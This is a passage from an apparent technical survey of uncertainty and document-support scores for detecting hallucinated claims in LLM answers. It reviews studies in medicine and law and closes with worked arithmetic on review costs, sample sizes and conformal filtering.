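For long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues used their own dataset. Of its 76 questions, 44 came from RAGTruth, where they picked the questions that had produced the most unsupported claims. GPT-4 wrote the other 32, which are technical questions such as how solar power generates electricity. Scoring each claim separately gave these prediction rejection ratios:

| Score | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Falcon 3B | Gemma 4B |
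|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim probability | −0.029 | 0.118 | 0.258 | 0.000 |
| Length-corrected probability | −0.081 | 0.090 | 0.165 | −0.071 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.115 | 0.138 | 0.219 | −0.003 |
| P(True) | 0.207 | 0.112 | 0.170 | 0.148 |
| CCP | 0.169 | 0.108 | 0.181 | 0.216 |
| AlignScore | 0.108 | 0.119 | 0.233 | 0.058 |
| FRANQ, no calibration | 0.181 | 0.162 | 0.362 | 0.200 |
| FRANQ, calibrated on all claims | 0.256 | −0.047 | 0.090 | 0.401 |
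| FRANQ, calibrated separately | 0.223 | 0.184 | 0.354 | 0.208 |

CCP, or claim-conditioned probability, is a version of token probability that tries to ignore doubts about wording.

Every score found fewer errors here than the best scores did on short answers. For each model, at least one intrinsic score beat AlignScore, but a different one each time: P(True) for Llama 3B, token entropy for Llama 8B, claim probability for Falcon and CCP for Gemma. Someone choosing a score in advance could easily have chosen badly. AlignScore matched or slightly beat the average of the five intrinsic scores for every model.

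FRANQ's advantage was clearer than on short answers, and it didn't depend on labelled claims. The uncalibrated version beat AlignScore for all four models and the best intrinsic score for two. Most of the benefit seems to come from the token probability computed without the passages. Among unfaithful claims in Llama 3B's answers, this score had a ratio of 0.303, compared with 0.028 for the ordinary claim probability and −0.007 for AlignScore.

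Calibration gave inconsistent results. Fitting to all claims gave the best result in the table for Gemma and one of the worst for Llama 8B. Much of this is probably because only 5% to 6% of the claims were false. The 300 training claims for Llama 8B contained only about 15 false ones, and the 500 test claims contained about 25. With so few, chance differences in how a handful were ranked could change these ratios a lot.

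All the models in these comparisons have between 3 and 12 billion parameters, which is small even by the standards of 2025. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make fewer errors but repeat a larger share of them consistently. The intrinsic scores might therefore do worse with larger models. A study of 76 mostly general questions also can't show which score would find more errors in answers about patients or contracts.

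### Would a better judge change the result?

AlignScore is a small model from 2023, and a different judge can give very different results. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a pair of entailment models and GPT-4 on HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers. The entailment models, set to catch about 95% of the hallucinations, also rejected 57% of the correct answers, while GPT-4 rejected 7%. GPT-4 may have caught fewer hallucinations, which would explain some of the difference.

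But a better judge could help only a little with the long answers in FRANQ's dataset. The passages supported 37% of Llama 3B's claims, yet 91% of the claims were true. Suppose a judge made perfect yes-or-no decisions about support and every false claim was unsupported, which is the most favourable case. Flagging every unsupported claim would then catch all the false ones, but about 86% of the flags would be on true claims.

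The AUROC would be about 0.70. Around 41% of the true claims are supported, and these rank below every false claim, as they should. The other 59% are unsupported and tie with the false claims, and each tie counts as half:

0.41 + 0.59 × 0.5 = 0.705

Many true claims had no support partly because the prompt told the models to take half of their details from the passages and half from their own knowledge. This makes the dataset good for studying the difference between faithful and factual claims, but it also makes errors harder to find with support scores than in many real tasks. If a hospital tells a model to summarise a record and add nothing, fewer true claims will lack support, so a low support score is more likely to indicate an error.

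### Irrelevant and falsified passages

Fadeeva and colleagues also damaged the passages on purpose. In one test, they replaced half the passages with unrelated ones, which lowered accuracy by an average of 7%. In another, they had GPT-4o rewrite half the passages with plausible mistakes, such as a wrong date, person or place. The table gives the rejection ratios for Llama 3B's short answers.

| Score | Original passages | Half irrelevant | Half falsified |
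|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.447 |
| Deg | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.406 |
| Token probability without passages | 0.247 | 0.220 | 0.412 |
| AlignScore | 0.207 | 0.234 | −0.028 |
| FRANQ | 0.541 | 0.553 | 0.478 |

Irrelevant passages made little difference to any score. With falsified passages, AlignScore did no better than random guessing, because a wrong answer copied from a falsified passage has as much support as a right answer copied from an accurate one. Semantic entropy and Deg also got worse, but they still found many of the errors.

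The token probability without passages improved from 0.247 to 0.412. The model had often learned the correct fact in training, so it assigned a low probability to the falsified version once the passage was removed. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore used this probability instead of semantic entropy for faithful claims in FRANQ. A user could make that change only if she already suspected the documents were unreliable.

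This would not help the pharmacist reading the discharge letter. A model's training data can include the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but it didn't include this patient's allergies. If FRANQ used the probability without the letter for both faithful and unfaithful claims, the false allergy would score 0.30 and the correct dose of apixaban only 0.40, so she would have to check both. A model's training can't show whether a document is right about one patient or one contract.

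The intrinsic scores may also have remained effective because half of the passages were still accurate. When passages disagree, a model may give different answers on different attempts, which raises semantic entropy. But *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 expressed more confidence in their wrong answers as the share of misleading passages rose. The effect was already noticeable when only some of the passages were misleading. The study used only questions that the models could answer correctly without any passages.

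Training can address part of this problem. *NOVA* (2026) trains models to state calibrated confidence even when the passages are irrelevant or contradict each other. Training seems less likely to help when a single passage is relevant and uncontradicted but wrong, like the letter.

### When unsupported claims are the errors

So far, an error has meant a false claim, but in a summary it is usually a claim that the source document doesn't support. Fadeeva and colleagues judged Llama 3B's long answers by both definitions, and the ranking of the uncertainty scores changed completely depending on which one they used.

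| Score | Ratio when errors are unfaithful claims | Ratio when errors are false claims |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.789 | 0.108 |
| Length-corrected probability | 0.315 | −0.081 |
| Claim probability | 0.298 | −0.029 |
| CCP | 0.135 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | −0.242 | 0.207 |
| Token probability without passages | −0.704 | 0.018 |

AlignScore is by far the best at finding unfaithful claims, as expected, because it was trained to measure support. P(True) is the best of these scores at finding false claims but worse than random at finding unfaithful ones. It is the model's estimate of whether a claim is true, and most of the unfaithful claims are true. The token probability without passages is even worse at finding unfaithful claims because it tends to be high for claims the model could have made from memory, which are often missing from the passages.

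Other studies of faithfulness also support checking against the document, though less strongly. *TPA* (2025) compares methods against RAGTruth's human labels. RAGAS, which uses a language model to judge support, had AUROCs of 0.729 and 0.754 for two Llama 2 models, while perplexity had 0.509 for both. (Perplexity ranks answers in the same order as length-corrected probability.) For Llama 3 8B, length-corrected entropy did best at 0.702, followed by RAGAS at 0.678 and perplexity at 0.624. Perplexity and entropy each have the same AUROC for both Llama 2 models, to four decimal places, which suggests that the researchers may not have scored each model's answers separately.

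Perplexity's results on RAGTruth also depend heavily on the model. In *LUMINA* (2025), its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across four models. A hospital that read the result for only one of them could conclude that perplexity is a reasonable way to find unsupported statements or that it is useless, depending on the model.

One study, *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026), found the opposite ranking. It compared perplexity with three document-grounded methods, including an entailment model and LettuceDetect, a model trained to find unsupported text. The tests used four models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters and two collections of questions. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 and beat the best document-grounded method in all eight combinations of model and question collection.

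The errors in this test were artificial. The researchers prompted a model to make one unsupported change to an answer, such as a different name, date or number, and kept the answer if a second model classified the change as unsupported. They also matched faithful and altered answers by length, so that a score couldn't separate them by length alone. But a model with the correct date in its prompt will assign a low probability to a deliberately altered date, whereas it gave its own errors a high enough probability to write them. When Ansari and Agrahari applied perplexity to RAGTruth, where the errors are real, its average AUROC was only 0.584.

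They also tested real errors by giving the models only the top search result. In two combinations of model and questions, unsupported answers then usually looked more certain than supported ones when scored by perplexity (AUROCs of 0.285 and 0.200). Sometimes the passage lacked the key fact and the model answered from memory. Other times the model declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage didn't mention. The 0.200 figure is imprecise because only 7 of the 100 answers were supported, but even the top of its 95% interval is below 0.40.

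Adding a second passage raised the two AUROCs to about 0.75, and a third and fourth raised them less. Low perplexity therefore indicates faithfulness only if the search has found the relevant facts. A reviewer can't tell from perplexity whether it has, so she would have to look at the passages or use a support score.

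## How well do these scores find errors in medicine and law?

Most tests of uncertainty scores use trivia, biographies or news summaries. In medicine, a few research groups have compared a score with doctors' judgments of what a model got wrong. Checking claims against patient records matched the doctors' judgments fairly well, but checking answers against treatment guidelines missed about half of the errors on new questions. Repeating a question made answers about medical images more accurate, mostly because it filtered out the hard questions. In law, a Stanford study measured how often legal research tools make errors but did not test a score for finding them.

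### Checking hospital summaries against patient records

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that checks a summary of a hospital stay against the patient's own notes. For each claim, the program retrieves up to 50 facts from the notes, and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters answers "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". It explains each verdict but gives no probability, so a reviewer can't tell which flagged claims to check first.

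In one summary, the program accepted 27 of 30 claims. It rejected a claim that doctors had put the patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since the nurses had written in their notes that the tube was for a procedure.

The test used the records of 100 patients, each with one summary by a doctor and one by the Llama model. Twenty-five clinicians labelled 13,290 statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. Roughly two thirds of the statements were single claims, and the rest were whole sentences from the same summaries. The final version of the data, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from other judges, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models.

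On the model-written summaries, VeriFact's best settings matched the clinicians' majority label on 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences. The clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician, but they compare its 92.7% for sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for claims.

A clinician is also more likely to agree with the majority than with a given colleague. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. If the 88.5% measures agreement between pairs, the average clinician matched the majority on about 94% of claims, compared with VeriFact's 88.8%. For sentences, the same calculation gives about 92%, which is almost identical to VeriFact's figure. The comparison slightly favours the clinicians,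 because each one's own vote counts towards the majority. VeriFact therefore seems close to a typical clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on claims.

The number of retrieved facts mattered most. With one of the best settings, going from 5 facts to 50 raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.66 to 0.88 on model-written claims, and agreement had not levelled off. A hospital that limits the number of retrieved facts to save money may therefore get many false alarms.

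### Doctors disagree most about the errors

These agreement figures don't show how many errors VeriFact finds. The notes supported most of the claims in the model-written summaries, so a program that accepted everything would also agree with the clinicians much of the time.

The labels are also least reliable for statements that may be unsupported, which are the ones that matter most. Among statements that at least one clinician called "not supported", agreement between clinicians was 31% to 34%. A two-to-one split gives 33%, so all three clinicians must rarely have chosen that label together. Some clinicians may have missed the relevant note or been stricter about partial support. When a program's label differs from the majority's on such a statement, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

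VeriFact also had trouble distinguishing claims that the notes contradict or only partly support ("not supported") from claims that the notes don't mention ("not addressed"). It chose "not supported" more often than the clinicians did, and "not addressed" less often. When the researchers merged the two labels, agreement on the doctor-written summaries rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. A "not supported" label therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the record contradicts the claim.

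Splitting medical text into separate claims creates errors. One model-written summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and an ultrasound of the heart, and said they showed no sign of heart infection or of infection around the eye. The splitting program turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, but a heart ultrasound can't show the eye.

### Do cited sources support medical answers?

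Answers to general medical questions can't be checked against a patient record, but they can be checked against any sources the model cites. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, put 1,200 questions to five models and checked whether the web pages the models cited supported their statements. GPT-4 wrote the questions, split the answers into statements and judged whether each page supported each statement, so nearly all of the labels came from a language model.

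Three doctors reviewed GPT-4's verdicts on whether a source supported a statement, and their majority opinion agreed with GPT-4 on 88.0% of 284 pairs. They may have agreed more often than if they had labelled the pairs without seeing the verdicts. The 88.0% also combines supported and unsupported statements, so it doesn't measure what share of the unsupported ones GPT-4 caught.

GPT-4 labeled about 30% of the statements as unsupported even when the answering model could search the web, and it found at least one such statement in nearly half of the answers. These are rough estimates, since 12% of the checked verdicts were in dispute. The later journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports that independent assessments by doctors also backed up the results.

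A reference can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a clinical tool that retrieves sources before answering, and confirmed none as fabricated. The models that Wu and colleagues tested without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. But Lotan, Omar and colleagues did not assess whether the references support the tool's claims, so we can learn little from their result about how far a doctor can rely on its answers.

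### Checking answers against cancer guidelines

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how many errors a document-grounded check finds. In its main tests, GPT-4o answers a medical question using passages from treatment guidelines, then splits its answer into claims. For each claim, it retrieves seven new passages and labels the claim true or false. The program also uses the question as a reference document, because the guidelines contain nothing about the individual patient.

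Four physicians then judged whether each verdict on the new cancer questions was right. One medically trained scientist, supervised by an expert in radiation oncology, judged the verdicts on the first set and the real cases.

| Questions | Claims | False claims caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to design the prompts | 428 | 78% | 66% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, new questions | 404 | 47% | 100% |
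| Real cases from a tumour board | 519 | 46% | 85% |
| Neurology | 474 | 52% | 86% |

(A tumour board is a meeting where specialists decide how to treat cancer patients.)

The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers chose their prompts using those same questions. On the three other sets, the program caught about half of the false claims. It seldom flagged a true one, so a doctor could take its warnings seriously, but she could not assume that the claims it didn't flag were safe.

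The 80% hallucination detection rate reported in the abstract matches only one result, for the medical model MedGemma on the questions used to design the prompts. On the tumour-board cases, GPT-4o detected 25% of the claims the rater classed as hallucinations. Only about 1% of the 519 claims, or roughly five, were in that class, so neither percentage is precise.

Adding solved examples to the prompt made the program miss fewer false claims but raise more false alarms. With no examples, it caught 44% of the false claims, and 95% of its flags were right. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of its flags were right. Vladika and colleagues preferred the prompt with four examples because they thought missing an error was worse than raising a false alarm.

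Medical training did not reliably help models catch false claims. MedGemma caught 83% of its false claims, compared with 46% for the general model it is based on. But OpenBioLLM caught 33%, compared with 61% for a general Llama model of the same size.

The program also rewrites the claims it flags. The rewrites improved half of the tumour-board answers and made 7.5% worse. When the program wrongly flagged a true claim from these cases, the rewritten claim was false 17% of the time. That is a reason to show a doctor the flagged claim and the guideline passage before changing the text.

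### Repeated answers about medical images

A radiology study tested repeated answers more directly. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model answered every question 15 times, then grouped its answers by meaning. The researchers discarded questions if the entropy across these groups was above 0.3, using base-10 logarithms (about 0.69 nats). This threshold allows considerable disagreement. If nine of the 15 answers have one meaning and six have another, the entropy is 0.29 and the question is kept.

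A medical student trained by two senior radiologists compared each model's main answer with a reference answer, and the radiologists decided the uncertain cases. Each answer was short enough to count as a single claim. The table shows accuracy before and after filtering, with the number of remaining questions in brackets.

| Question | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, after filtering | GPT-4.1, all | GPT-4.1, after filtering |
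|---|---|---|---|---|
| What type of scan is this? (125) | 81.6% | 84.2% (114) | 83.2% | 85.2% (115) |
| In which plane? (125) | 71.2% | 79.0% (105) | 76.0% | 77.8% (117) |
| Which organ? (125) | 69.6% | 77.3% (75) | 80.8% | 83.6% (110) |
| What is abnormal? (125) | 13.6% | 36.4% (11) | 12.8% | 9.7% (31) |
| What is the diagnosis? (206) | 34.0% | 48.3% (29) | 34.5% | 45.2% (126) |

Overall, filtering raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it left only 334 questions and discarded about 110 that the model had answered correctly. For GPT-4.1, the abstract gives an increase from 54.8% to 63.8%. The second number appears to be a mistake, because the results for the separate groups of questions combine to 68.3%, which matches the paper's stated gain of 13.5 percentage points.

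Much of the improvement comes from a change in the mix of questions. After filtering, 88% of GPT-4o's remaining questions were about the type of scan, the plane or the organ, compared with 53% at the start. If its accuracy on each kind of question had stayed the same, the new mix alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 69%. That accounts for roughly 70% of the gain, and the share is similar for GPT-4.1. The score is good at detecting difficult questions, but filtering them out leaves mostly basic ones, such as which organ is shown, that a radiologist can already answer.

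On questions about abnormalities, where a radiologist might want help, filtering by entropy did not make the answers safe. GPT-4.1 gave fairly consistent answers to 31 of these questions, and 28 of those answers were wrong. Their low entropy could make a radiologist trust these wrong answers more.

### Exam questions and lists of diagnoses

Token probabilities have been good at finding errors in answers to medical exam questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports AUROCs of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o on licensing examinations. Token entropy gave the same values. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC was 0.84 for token probability and 0.77 for perplexity.

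Exam answers are easy to label as right or wrong because every question has an official answer. The questions also give the model the relevant facts about the patient, whereas a doctor may not yet know which facts are relevant. The results are therefore better evidence about medical knowledge than about errors in a patient's notes.

Adapting a score to clinical work can change what it measures. The *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) applies semantic entropy to differential diagnoses, which are lists of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. It collects several lists for the same case, pools all the diagnoses and groups those with the same meaning. If the entropy exceeds a cut-off, the case gets an extra review.

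In the paper, an entropy of 0 means complete agreement and higher values mean more disagreement. But a model that gives the same three diagnoses every time would have an entropy of 1.10 nats before any rescaling, because pooling its lists produces three equally large groups. To measure disagreement, the program would need to compare whole lists or check separately how often each diagnosis appears.

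### Records that are incomplete, outdated or wrong

A patient's record is a less reliable reference than an encyclopedia article. The records in the VeriFact test come mainly from intensive care and lack notes from ordinary wards, the emergency department and outpatient visits. The doctors who wrote the original summaries could use those notes and had talked to their patients. So many of their statements have no support in the available record, though they may well be true.

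This made the doctors' summaries harder to check. Even with the two unsupported labels merged, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians on only 79.2% of claims. Chung and colleagues expect a similar problem if a doctor edits a model's draft and adds something that isn't in the notes. VeriFact could then flag the doctor's correction and accept the sentence it replaced. The problem is greater for patients new to the hospital, whose records are nearly empty. Every patient in the test had at least ten notes, so the results don't show how well VeriFact works for new patients.

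Errors also persist because clinicians copy old text into new notes. A later note may correct a mistaken diagnosis, but the earlier notes stay in the record, and VeriFact treats everything it retrieves as true. If five notes repeat the same mistake, a search may return all five and leave less room for the correction. VeriFact can give the judge the date of each fact, but this made little difference. Chung and colleagues suspect that the judge gave little weight to time.

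Abbreviations can mislead a judge even when the record is correct. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that "OD" means "once daily" in Britain but "right eye" in North America, and that "AF" can mean atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) or afebrile (without a fever). A judge that picks the wrong meaning could reject a faithful claim or accept a dangerous one.

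Some published papers cite studies that don't exist, so a claim can match a published sentence exactly even though the evidence behind that sentence is made up. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes researchers who say that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains errors.

### What a summary leaves out

Scoring each claim can't detect omissions, because an omitted fact leaves no claim to score. If a model summarises the discharge letter and leaves out the apixaban, every remaining claim may be faithful and true, but the patient's family doctor doesn't learn about the blood thinner.

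Such omissions are common. Artsi and colleagues describe a study of summaries that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for 100 emergency department visits. The table shows the share of summaries with each problem.

| Problem | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate statement | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Clinically relevant omission | 50% | 47% |
| None of these | 10% | 33% |

The newer model made far fewer inaccurate statements but left out important information almost as often. The omissions included a heart murmur, a cut and a specialist consultation. Both models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But if accuracy continues to improve faster than completeness, claim scores will miss a growing share of the remaining problems.

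A program could reverse the check by splitting the record into claims and looking for each one in the summary. Most should be missing, since a summary should be short, so someone would have to decide which facts are important for this patient. Generating several summaries might help a little. If seven of ten drafts mention apixaban, its absence from the final one is suspicious, but a fact the model always leaves out would still go unnoticed.

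The same problem affects medical advice. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* argues that checking isolated statements is not enough, because doctors also judge whether an answer accounts for details such as how long symptoms have lasted and the patient's other illnesses. For example, every statement an answer makes about a treatment can be correct even if the treatment is wrong for a patient with kidney failure.

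### Errors in legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 200 legal questions, put them to GPT-4 and three research tools that retrieve legal sources, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement. The three legal tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, although some of the companies had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations.

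LexisNexis's tool answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's answered 42%. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, either not answering the question or not backing its statements with proper citations. The companies may have improved these products since 2024. The percentages apply to whole answers, so they don't show what share of individual claims was wrong.

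Magesh and colleagues report that Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. A document-grounded score should easily catch this error if the scoring program compares the claim with the actual rules.

In a test question, the LexisNexis tool applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The text of *Casey* still states that standard, so a support score based on it would be high. To catch the error, the scoring system would need information that a later decision had overruled the case. Comparing repeated answers might also miss the error, because the old standard probably appears many times in a model's training data.

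Ask Practical Law AI accepted a question's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage, then added more false information. She had joined the decision. Paraphrasing the question might not expose the error, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the false premise.

Finding the right legal source is also hard. Two passages may use nearly the same words but apply in different states or at different times, and an exception may override a general rule. Judges build on earlier opinions, so the answer may depend on several cases. When the law isn't settled, even experts may be unable to label a claim true or false.

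These difficulties concern questions about what the law is. Magesh and colleagues point out that for contract analysis and document summaries, it matters more whether a tool is faithful to the text it receives. A support score suits those tasks better, since a claim about a contract's notice period can be checked against the contract.

There is less evidence on intrinsic scores for legal questions. In Tao and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the scores worked less well for law than for mathematics and physics. Law firms therefore have reason not to rely on results from other subjects, but choosing among fixed answers is also very different from writing a legal memo.

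### Some errors matter more than others

AUROC and balanced accuracy count every error equally. A wrong discharge date and a false penicillin allergy each count as one, although only the allergy is likely to change which antibiotic a patient gets. Suppose there are nine wrong dates and one false allergy. A score that finds all the dates but misses the allergy catches nine of the ten errors, and so does a score that finds the allergy and eight of the dates, but a doctor would prefer the second score.

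Serious errors may also be concentrated in one kind of task. Artsi and colleagues describe a study that compared GPT-4 with established drug-interaction databases, using real patients' medication lists. The databases identified 280 clinically relevant interactions, and GPT-4 identified 80. For interactions that disturb the heart's electrical rhythm, which can be fatal, the databases identified 85 and GPT-4 identified 8. Asking GPT-4 specifically about this danger raised its total to only 19. Scores for the interactions GPT-4 listed would not reveal the ones it missed.

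Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how harmful answers were, on a scale where 100 is best. GPT-4o's answers averaged 95 before the guideline check and 94 after it, although human raters thought the check had improved a fifth of them. Either few of the corrections affected patient safety or GPT-4.1's ratings missed the ones that did. Finding out would require doctors to label how serious each error is, as well as whether each claim is wrong.

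### From stored cases to everyday use

These studies use material from medical and legal practice, but in artificial conditions.

| Study | From practice | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Hospital records | No doctor used the verdicts to treat a patient |
| Vladika and colleagues | 40 tumour-board cases | Raters judged the answers afterwards |
| Wienholt and colleagues | 206 images from routine examinations | Stored images with known diagnoses |
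| Lotan and colleagues | A clinical research tool | 150 standardised questions |
| Magesh and colleagues | Products sold to lawyers | Questions written by researchers |

*Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) studied summaries written inside a hospital's record system, a setting closer to daily work. The model's summaries needed less editing than the physicians' but contained more invented statements, though the study's time limits may have affected the physicians' writing. Doctors may be less inclined to look for invented statements in a draft they find well written, and the study did not test whether an uncertainty score would help them find these errors.

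Vladika and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which clinicians trusted cancer treatment recommendations more when they could see separate claims linked to guidelines than when they got a more traditional explanation. But in Vladika and colleagues' own test, the check missed 54% of the false claims in real cancer cases, so added trust could lead doctors to accept errors they would otherwise have questioned.

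None of these studies tested document-grounded and intrinsic scores on the same expert-labelled claims. The VeriFact dataset would allow this comparison for patient records. It includes the model-written summaries, the clinicians' labels and the prompts, and it specifies the exact version of the Llama model that wrote the text. Because that model is openly available, researchers could compute its token probabilities for every claim, generate repeated summaries and see which scores find the statements the clinicians rejected.

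## When is a score good enough to let a claim pass without review?

Whether a claim can skip review depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do and how much a review costs. Where errors are serious, the acceptable risk may be well below 1%, and it takes hundreds of labelled claims to show that a score meets such a limit. Conformal filtering removes doubtful claims from an answer and offers a mathematical guarantee about the rest. But the guarantee holds only on average over many answers, and strict settings can delete most of the text.

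### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a review

If reviewers catch every error, letting a claim through unchecked is cheaper than reviewing it when

probability of error × cost of an error < cost of a review

If an error is as bad as the work of 200 reviews, a claim should skip review only when its chance of being wrong is below 1/200, or 0.5%. At the VeriFact clinicians' speed of about two and a half minutes per label, 200 reviews would take a little over eight hours. A false penicillin allergy might be far worse. If it is as bad as 2,000 reviews, the limit falls to 0.05%. If a wrong discharge date is only as bad as five reviews, its limit is 20%, so a hospital shouldn't use the same limit for both.

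Reviewers also miss errors, which makes a review less valuable. If they catch 80% of errors, the 0.5% limit rises to 0.5%/0.8, or about 0.6%.

The limit on error risk applies to each claim, not to the average across claims that pass. Suppose 900 claims have a 0.1% risk of error and 100 have a 4% risk. The average is 0.49%, which looks acceptable, but the 100 riskier claims should have gone to a reviewer.

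### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Selective answering means letting through only the claims with the lowest uncertainty and withholding the rest or sending them to a person. AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks errors above correct claims, isn't enough to determine whether selective answering is safe. To illustrate, two invented scores rate the same 1,000 claims, 50 of which are false.

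The first score gives 45 of the false claims more uncertainty than any true claim. The other five are confident errors, with less uncertainty than any true claim. The AUROC is 45/50, or 0.90. The second score places all 50 false claims above 855 of the 950 true claims and below the other 95, so its AUROC is 855/950, also 0.90. If an error costs 200 reviews, the costs are:

| Policy | Claims passed | Errors passed | Claims reviewed | Total cost, in reviews |
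|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First score | 955 | 5 | 45 | 1,045 |
| Second score | 855 | 0 | 145 | 145 |
| Pass everything | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 10,000 |

The second score saves most of the review work, but using the first costs more than reviewing every claim. Changing the cut-off can't fix the first score, because its five confident errors are always the first claims to pass. Even if all 950 true claims pass with them, 0.52% of the passed claims are false.

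The cost rule also requires the score to be well calibrated for the lowest-risk claims. The usual calibration error averages over all claims, so it can be small even if the score is badly wrong for those claims.

### How many claims to test

A hospital that wants to verify a 0.5% limit has to label claims that would pass and count the errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent claims is

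(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with finding no errors. For small p, the result is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Finding no errors in 100 claims therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is probably below 0.5%, the hospital needs about 600 claims with no errors, which would take 25 hours to label at the VeriFact clinicians' speed. It needs about 950 claims if one error turns up and about 1,260 if two do.

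The 600 claims must be a random sample of those that would pass, and the hospital must choose the cut-off before it sees the labels. If it tries twenty cut-offs and reports the one with no errors, the bound no longer holds. The test also covers only the average error rate of the passed claims, so the hospital should check the claims closest to the cut-off separately.

Claims from one answer are not independent, since a model that confuses two drugs may get several claims wrong at once. In the extreme case, all 20 claims in an answer are right or wrong together. Then 600 claims from 30 answers are worth only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10%. For weaker links, a standard approximation is

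effective number of claims = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of claims per answer and r is the correlation between their errors. With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, 600 claims count as about 207, and the bound is about 1.4%. Taking one random claim from each of 600 answers avoids this problem.

### Conformal filtering

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to set a threshold that will work at a chosen rate on new ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to the claims in a model's answer. With 99 labelled answers and a target of at most 10% of answers containing an error, the procedure is as follows:

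1. A language model splits each answer into claims, and a person labels each claim as correct or not.
2. A program gives each claim a confidence score.
3. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that leaves only correct claims.
4. It sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the 90th.
5. In each new answer, it deletes every claim that scores below this threshold, and a language model joins the remaining claims into a text.

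The discharge letter illustrates step 3. FRANQ, which combines support scores with intrinsic ones, gave the two true claims 0.93 and 0.95, the false allergy claim 0.89 and the warfarin claim 0.17. The lowest safe threshold for this answer is therefore just above 0.89.

For n labelled answers and an error target α, the program takes the threshold at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the new answer comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, its own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case filtering leaves only correct claims.

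The guarantee holds with any confidence score, even a random one, but a poor score makes the program delete more true claims.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, on average, at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim. The average is over new questions and possible sets of labelled answers, so a particular threshold may do better or worse. With 99 labelled answers, the true figure typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on only 25 answers at a time, and the share of correct answers in their tests had a standard deviation of about nine points.

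The target also applies to whole answers, while the cost rule applies to individual claims. Suppose 10% of answers contain errors and each answer has 20 claims. If each faulty answer has one false claim, 0.5% of all claims are false. If each has four, 2% of all claims are false, but the guarantee holds in both cases.

An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claim. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover whether the remaining text answers the question, or whether the program deleted a warning the reader needed. The guarantee also depends on the model in step 5 joining the claims without adding or removing any.

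### How much text disappears

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions of each kind. Their best practical score was the number of repeated answers, out of five, that contained the claim.

| Questions | Answers without errors, before | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Google searches | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
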